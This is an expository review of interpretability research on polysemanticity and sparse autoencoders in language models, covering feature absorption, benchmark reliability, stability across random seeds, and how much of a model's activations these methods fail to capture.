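The simplest case is a rotation, as in the two-neuron example of French text and dogs, where the features do not interfere with each other but do not line up with individual neurons.

Chance can also put two features on the same neuron. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues found this in networks with at least as many neurons as features, and called it incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity during training kept those features there. If 100 features each settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron. Even with 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would.

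A neuron may also hold part of a calculation or code that involves several concepts. A network can multiply x and y by using the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

Neurons that help compute (x + y)² respond to both inputs, even though the layer has more than enough neurons to represent the two separately. A layer could also use three neurons to encode eight categories in binary. Each neuron would be on for four categories that might have nothing else in common, and identifying the category would require all three neurons.

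Finally, concepts may share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which a model may arrange in a circle that reflects their order. Treating each day as an independent feature would lose this relationship.

The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish these causes in a real model, and a reason for caution about each.

| Cause | Supporting evidence | Reason for caution |
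|---|---|---|
| Superposition | A specified readout recovers more features than the layer has dimensions | The search method may have split one feature into several |
| Rotation | One rotation gives every feature its own axis and leaves no interference | The rotation may fail for rare features that nobody tested |
| Chance at the start of training | Retraining from new random weights pairs different features, even in a wide layer | Superposition can also pair unrelated features differently in each run |
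| Nonlinear or combined code | A nonlinear readout succeeds where a linear one fails | Two features in opposite directions also defeat a linear readout |
| Related concepts | The arrangement matches a known relationship, and changing it changes the model's answers about that relationship | Features that rarely occur together can form regular shapes too |

Most of these tests require a list of the model's features, which researchers must estimate, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Retraining a large model to compare its neurons is rarely practical. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Superposition is a well-supported mechanism in toy models and a working hypothesis for large ones.

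### Weights between overlapping features

Superposition would make circuits hard to read even if researchers knew every feature exactly. Researchers measure how strongly one feature directly affects another by computing a virtual weight, which they get by tracing the path from the direction the first feature writes to the direction the second reads. If the features overlap with others, their virtual weights include interference.

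Suppose a network stores red, green and blue as directions pointing from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, and a later layer should copy each colour. The virtual weight from red to red is 1, as intended. The weight from red to green is −1/2, which looks as though red suppresses green. Copying does not need this connection, which exists only because the two directions are not perpendicular.

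In this example, the real weights are larger than the interference, so a researcher could remove the interference by ignoring every weight below 1. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied real weights that vary in strength. They trained a network to imitate a circuit whose connections had random strengths between 0 and 1, using only 16 dimensions for 128 features. The real weights and the interference overlapped in size, so any cut-off would remove some real connections or keep some false ones. They describe these results as preliminary.

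Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference: the difference between a weight and the value it would have had without superposition, or any weight whose removal does not make the model's predictions worse. Both require a lot of computation because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. In a simpler toy model, they also compared two networks trained from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other.

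In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained one-block transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with more interpretable units and calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, units and outputs.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The error rarely matters because other paths through the model outweigh it. None of the three main paths ranks "E" first, but all of them score it fairly highly, so it has the highest total when the model adds their scores.

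Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changed the model's output, and whether removing it made the predictions better or worse. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Some large weights were meaningful, such as those connecting a unit for Chinese text to the characters it predicts. A circuit diagram that includes only the largest weights can therefore show connections that harm the predictions and omit others the model depends on.

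Ranking weights by their effect on the output worked better. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but only some of those with moderate effects were. Removing the 85% with the smallest effects raised the model's prediction error by less than 0.1, compared with a training error of about 3.3. That still left around 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better ranking would not help much and that researchers need to describe the model in different units.

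## Separating shared concepts with a sparse autoencoder and checking the result

Superposition makes neurons hard to label, but if a layer represents features as directions and only a few are active at a time, researchers may be able to work out the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model.

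### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes an activation vector h in two steps. The encoder turns h into a list z with one number per latent, and the decoder turns z into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of the matrix E determines which activations turn on a latent. Each column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its value. The vectors b and c are constants that training also adjusts. In the standard version, training minimises the average, over many activations, of

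|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

When dictionaries reconstruct activations equally well, the penalty determines which one training favors. In the earlier two-neuron example of French text and dogs, one dictionary could have a latent for each concept and another could have latents along the neuron axes. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, although the second needs separate latents for positive and negative neuron values because latents cannot be negative.

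For French text alone, the activations are (0.71, 0.71). The dictionary of concepts represents them with one latent of value 1, for a penalty of 1, while the dictionary of neuron axes uses two latents of value 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. When both properties are present, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the penalties are 2 for the dictionary of concepts and 1.41 for the neuron axes. If the properties are independent and equally common, the dictionary of concepts has the lower average penalty as long as each property is present less than about 59% of the time, so the method depends on features being fairly rare.

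Anyone training an SAE has to choose how many latents it has (its width) and how many can be active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 active on average. A wider SAE can store more directions, and one with more active latents can combine more of them. Both changes usually reduce the reconstruction error, but they also change which directions the SAE learns.

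SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole.

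Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the case for SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) by training them on a one-layer language model and finding latents for recognisable concepts, such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Korznikov and colleagues recount that researchers then applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. This work showed that SAEs can produce interpretable units, but it is harder to show that these units are the model's own features.

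### How a specific latent absorbs a general feature

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still learn a latent that is inactive on some inputs where its concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the sparsity penalty favours this outcome when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Now consider an SAE with two latents:

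- Latent 1 reads s − δt and writes s.
- Latent 2 reads t and writes t + δs.

The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the general feature is taken over by latent 2. Each latent's value is the dot product of the activation and the direction that latent reads, or zero if the dot product is negative.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S: s | 1 | 0 | s | 1 |
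| "short": s + t | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, latent 1 is active on every word that starts with S except "short". If words starting with S make up 25% of inputs and "short" makes up 5%, the average penalty is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

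In this construction, latent 2 can write a longer vector without increasing the penalty. In some SAEs, every decoder direction must have length 1. Latent 2 then needs a value of 1.41 at full absorption, so the penalty on "short" still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. In a variation where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent stayed on when both features were present, but its value dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

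The team found the same pattern in a published SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

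To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers prompted it to name the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

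Researchers cannot detect absorption from a list of top-activating examples, because the list contains only inputs on which the latent is active. They also need inputs they have independently labelled as containing the concept. They can then measure recall, the share of those inputs that activate the latent, and precision, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. In the Gemma SAEs, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active, and low precision and high recall when many were. A latent that seems to track deception could have similar gaps, so its inactivity would be weak evidence that a text is honest.

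### Splitting, merging and curved features

Absorption is a harmful form of splitting. Splitting happens when a wider SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones. A latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra and geometry. In one Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lower-case l.

This kind of splitting does little harm if researchers find all the parts, but someone who ablated only the lower-case latent would underestimate how much the model relies on the letter. Chanin and colleagues look for the parts by training a probe on the most useful latent, then on the two most useful, and so on. If an extra latent clearly improves the probe, it probably covers cases that the others miss.

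SAEs can also merge features that often occur together. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each is on 10% of the time, and both are on together 5% of the time. If the SAE has only one latent for them and reads it linearly, pointing it along one feature accounts for half of their combined variance, while pointing it halfway between them accounts for 72%. The merged latent responds to both features, much like a polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues cite Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that SAEs mix correlated features when too few latents are active and produce other mixtures when too many are active.

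Some concepts, such as quantities that vary continuously, may lie along a curve rather than a single direction. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found such a curve in a model that counts the characters in a line of text. An SAE has to approximate a curve with straight directions. If the values of a concept form a circle and only one latent can be active at a time, 4 evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, 12 leave 2.3%, and 36 leave 0.25%.

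Adding latents keeps improving the reconstruction long after there are more latents than dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this for SAEs trained on a circle, where the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. The paper also raises the concern that a large SAE may cover a common curve more finely instead of finding rarer features.

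Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved representations of colours, temperatures and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model's computation depends on this shape.

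An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of latents that jointly encode every value. The five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues trained instead spread the curve over a larger set of partly redundant latents, many of which responded to only part of it. When the values were years, some latents were active on every tenth year, and others carried information about the decade.

An accurate description of one of these latents can still miss the larger structure. Changing one latent can also push the activation off the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason such edits often work poorly. They had more success finding latents that belong together by looking at which ones were active together than by comparing decoder directions. They describe this as a workaround until methods exist that look for curves directly.

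### Testing SAEs on features that researchers already know

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to compare with an SAE's latents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. To match this data, they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time.

The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and at least one latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.

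When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common features.

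An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of the directions that produced them. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many dictionaries contain a combination that comes close to a given activation. The experiment does not show how many features an SAE recovers from a language model, whose features are not random directions and often occur together. TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset with related features, so its advantage was not limited to the simplest setting.

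Board games allow a similar test on a trained network, because researchers know the position of every piece. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from game records. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board from high-precision latents, and 0.48 on how well the best single latent identified each board property. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures.

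SAEs trained on an untrained network with the same design scored only 0.01 and 0.11 on these two tests. The chess model's SAEs had therefore found information that the model learned in training, but the probes show that they missed some of it.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

For language models, researchers have to use indirect tests, such as whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs that could learn little about directions would pass these tests too. They trained three kinds of control on real activations:

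- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents write stay at random values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that latents read stay at random values, but training still adjusts their thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the written directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In the test of automated interpretability, a language model described each latent from texts that activated it. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts, half of which activated the latent, would do so. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best control about 0.87, while guessing would score 0.50.

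The next table gives results on three other measures for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing tests how well a single latent classifies a named concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
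|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These results show that an SAE can score well without freely learning its directions, so a good score is weak evidence that its latents match the model's features. The results don't rule out a benefit from training the directions, though, because no control matched the fully trained SAE on every test, and different controls came closest on different tests. Across two models and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

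The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it may sound. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent with a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. Training could then raise its similarity to that feature to about 0.6 while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, which would build a large part of a real feature into the latent. This objection does not apply to the fully frozen decoder, which still scored 0.69 on probing, where guessing would score 0.50.

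Controls for TopK SAEs also performed nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to language models. But tests that barely distinguish trained SAEs from controls provide little evidence about which design recovers more real features.

The difference was clearer in a test of control over a known circuit. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", completes it with "Mary". They tested whether changing a limited number of latents could reproduce the effect of patching in an activation from an altered prompt. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones on this test.

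In this task, learned directions gave researchers more precise control. The limit on the number of latents may explain why the result differs from the editing test's, since enough random directions can approximate almost any change. Success on the circuit test still would not show that the edited latents are the model's own features, because the test measures only their effect on the output.

### How far to trust the benchmark scores

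SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that its creators compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, and that the designs ranked differently depending on the measure. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design, but worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. A single score would hide this trade-off, so the creators report the measures separately.

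Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and checked some tests against known features in artificial data. The table shows how large the difference between two single-run scores must be to be reliable.

| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference | Result of the audit |
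|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | Whether a latent classifies a named concept | 0.004 | Most reliable test overall |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | The same | 0.035 | Broadly follows recovery of known features |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts activity | 0.016 | Impossible to check on artificial features |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents corrects a biased classifier | 0.031 | Ranked an SAE with exact features below 11 of 35 trained ones |
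| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents affects only the intended class | 0.083 | Scores fell as training continued |

Chanin recommends against spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the correlation test removed 500 latents, SAEs that had recovered more of the known features tended to score lower. Probing with 16 latents gave almost every trained SAE a score above 0.99 on single features, even though their average similarity to the known directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

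The tests are also poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions more reliably than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best for each seed. A small improvement on one run is therefore weak evidence that a new design is better. By the same standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in automated interpretability is probably real, although the two studies used different SAEs and procedures.

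### What changes with the random seed

Two SAEs can learn different latents from the same data because they started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even though TopK did best at recovering known directions in artificial data.

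Small dictionaries can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 latents, trained on representations of whole sentences. Across five training runs, an average of 93.3% of latents had a match in another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that in larger SAEs, common latents with clear meanings tend to recur and rare ones tend to vary. It recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

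Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how stable individual latents are across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 and chose one SAE as a reference. For each latent in the reference SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

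The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones and were more likely to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them also had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity.

The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered a similar subspace in each run. A subspace contains every combination of a given set of directions, and different sets can produce the same subspace, as the concept directions and the neuron axes do in the two-neuron example. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features could cause this kind of instability, because several sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

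A stable subspace supports a claim about a group of latents, but not about any one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so even the claim about the group is fairly broad and allows many different interpretations.

A latent can also reappear in every training run without matching a feature of the model. The sparsity penalty favours absorption regardless of the starting weights, so retraining could repeatedly produce a "starts with S" latent that misses "short". Finding the same latent again rules out an accident of one training run, but researchers still need labelled examples to find its exceptions and interventions to test whether the model uses it.

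## Measuring what a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Even an SAE with stable, well-described latents rebuilds only part of each activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the reconstruction error is

e = h − ĥ

Researchers also call a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error "dark matter". An explanation in terms of latents does not cover this error, so anyone judging the explanation needs to know how large the error is and whether the model uses the information in it.

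### Variance and loss

The usual measure of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the explained variance. FVU is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than using the average activation every time.

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that direction. Researchers therefore also run the model with ĥ in place of h and measure how much its loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

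FVU and the increase in loss can diverge. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models at several points in each block. FVU was similar at every point, but replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP layer. This is probably because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, while a single layer's output is only one addition to it.

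Many studies convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered, which compares the SAE with an ablation of the same activation:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12.5, while setting the activation to its average raises the loss to 5.5. The SAE then recovers (12.5 − 2.8)/10 = 97% of the loss with the zero baseline, but (5.5 − 2.8)/3 = 90% with the mean baseline.

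The SAE does the same damage with either baseline, but it scores higher against the more destructive one. Shi and colleagues report that SAEBench uses a baseline of zero, while Makelov and colleagues argue for the mean, so scores from the two are not comparable. The raw losses are more informative. A rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter, which is hard to guess from "97% recovered".

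Loss recovered also stops being useful for comparing SAEs once it is close to 100%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one configuration, the extra data raised loss recovered only from 99.5% to 99.7%, but the measured rate of absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general feature, rose from about 10% to 21%.

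### Extrapolating to larger dictionaries

Wider SAEs make smaller errors, but the improvement slows down. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied published SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 latents active at a time. If w is the number of latents, their fitted curve is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × w^(−0.317)

With 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125, so the SAE leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained. With a million latents, the second term is 0.033 and about 22% is unexplained. Halving the second term takes roughly nine times as many latents.

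As w grows, the second term approaches zero and the curve flattens out at 18.6%. This floor is an extrapolation. To see how much depends on the shape of the curve, we can draw another one that has no floor but agrees with the fit at both 16,384 and a million latents:

| Latents | Unexplained, fitted curve | Unexplained, curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 26.1% |
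| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| About 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.3% |

The curves differ by about one percentage point in the middle of the range, but by almost seven at a billion latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found that a power law plus a constant best fitted the errors of their SAEs, which is some independent support for a floor. Still, a good fit at the widths researchers have tried cannot establish what happens at much larger widths.

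There is also no mathematical reason for a floor at 18.6%. With enough latents, an SAE could have a direction close to every possible activation and rebuild each one with a single latent. In the 3,584 dimensions of this layer, that would take an impossibly large dictionary, and its latents would explain nothing. The floor, if it exists, is therefore specific to SAEs of practical size with a particular limit on active latents. Shi and colleagues add that the floor does not follow from the minimum overlap between features in superposition, because that bound applies to reading features with a linear map, not to rebuilding activations.

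### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues found that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They fitted a linear regression from h to e on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. Across SAEs for three models, R², the share of variance explained, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. A separate regression predicted only the error's squared length, |e|², with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

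If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for some direction u of length 1, its error contains (u · h)u, which is a linear function of the activation h. Error that can be predicted linearly from h therefore suggests that the SAE consistently misses certain directions.

Short reconstructions alone don't explain the predicted error. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the SAE had found the right directions and only made every reconstruction too short, the predicted error would point the same way as h, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

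The R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates, so it can differ from the share of the error's total variance that the regression predicts. If the vector has two coordinates, one with a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2 and the other with a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only (1.8 + 0.8)/10 = 26% of the total variance.

Engels and colleagues also compared errors on the same tokens across SAEs of different widths. They could predict a larger SAE's squared errors well by multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant, so both SAEs mostly had large errors in the same contexts. The floor in the fitted curve, if real, could explain this. It would make up 60% of the error at 16,384 latents and 85% at a million, so most of the error on a difficult token would have a source that extra latents do not remove.

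An average FVU can therefore be low even when the error on the relevant text is large, and a wider SAE may not reduce that error much. Anyone using an SAE to explain a particular behaviour should check its error on prompts that produce that behaviour.

### Possible sources of the error

Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three parts:

e = features not yet learned + dense structure + error introduced by the SAE

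Dense structure is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot capture, such as noise. The sparse autoencoder introduces error when it gives a feature a slightly wrong direction or value.

Rare features probably account for much of the error that shrinks as SAEs get wider. Engels and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs were more likely to have learned concepts, such as cities or chemical elements, that occurred more often. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs likewise recovered mainly the most common artificial features. Rare features do not obviously explain an error floor, although a long enough tail of them could make the error fall so slowly that it appears to have reached one.

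Dense structure would explain a floor on the error more naturally. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise. Doubling the width reduced the error by only about 3%. On GPT-2 small, doubling the width reduced the part of the error that shrank with width by about 16%. The error from a noise-like component in real activations would therefore barely shrink as SAEs grew. But the test doesn't show that such a component exists, and nobody has isolated one in a trained model.

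**Fitting faults** include latents that never activate and sparsity penalties that make active latents too weak. To test the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and used a search procedure to choose better values for the same number of latents. This reduced the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3–5%, so most of the error did not come from choosing badly among the decoder's directions, though the directions themselves could still be wrong.

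How much an SAE leaves out also depends on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and recovered more loss. So part of the gap is avoidable on a narrow range of text. The comparison doesn't show whether that part comes from fitting faults or rare features, because a specialised SAE also has fewer features to cover.

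Engels and colleagues tried to separate the sources of the error by dividing it into the part their regression predicted and the remainder. In the middle layers, widening the SAE reduced the predictable part but left the remainder roughly constant. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained in the remainder and 54% in the predictable part. The researchers concluded that unlearned features are mostly in the predictable part and that the SAE itself introduces much of the remainder.

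The difference between 59% and 54% is small. When tested, the method worked on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents but failed on sums of random directions. The division is therefore better treated as tentative evidence about each source than as a measurement of it.

The remainder affects the model even if the SAE introduces it. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

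### Figures for large models

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs of three widths on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. Some more recent SAEs seem to do far better, but their scores can be misleading.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. However, almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, because a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. If s is the share of variance along this direction, then

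FVU = s × (FVU along it) + (1 − s) × (FVU elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, 1 − s, is about 0.0011, and the SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. They left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that is only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.04%, of the total variance. Across the models that Delisle and Tan measured, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

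The same problem affects some published SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall FVU. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, it was about 99 times the overall FVU. That difference almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes. The original Gemma Scope SAEs, which Engels and colleagues used, showed little difference between the two figures.

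A dominant direction can also distort judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they ablated each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Ablating one latent breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, even though that latent may not correspond to anything in the model.

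Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models, so fitting faults can cause a large part of the error in one model and very little in another.

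### Small components with large effects

McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, is an open problem. Variance doesn't measure how much the missing part matters, because a small part of an activation can control what the model does.

The clearest example is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and called the method the Jacobian lens.

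To get a vector for a concept, they then recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a lens component (its best approximation using 16 lens directions) and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced one concept's component with another's, such as soccer's with rugby's. Swapping the lens component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance.

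The researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so these figures compare the components' directions, not their effects at natural strength. The component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, which has 93.5%, so rescaling increased its relative strength almost fourfold. The lens also selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so some advantage in a naming task is unsurprising.

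A second experiment is less open to the objection about naming, because it tested concepts that the model used but did not output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The researchers built vectors for these intermediate concepts without using the lens, and the lens component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the vectors' variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping this component changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

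The lens component matters more for some tasks than for others. When the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish.

An SAE that rebuilt everything except the lens component could therefore explain most of the variance and still lose what the model needs for multi-step reasoning. Shi and colleagues note that the experiments did not test whether any actual SAE does this. They add that the models are proprietary and that they found no independent replication.

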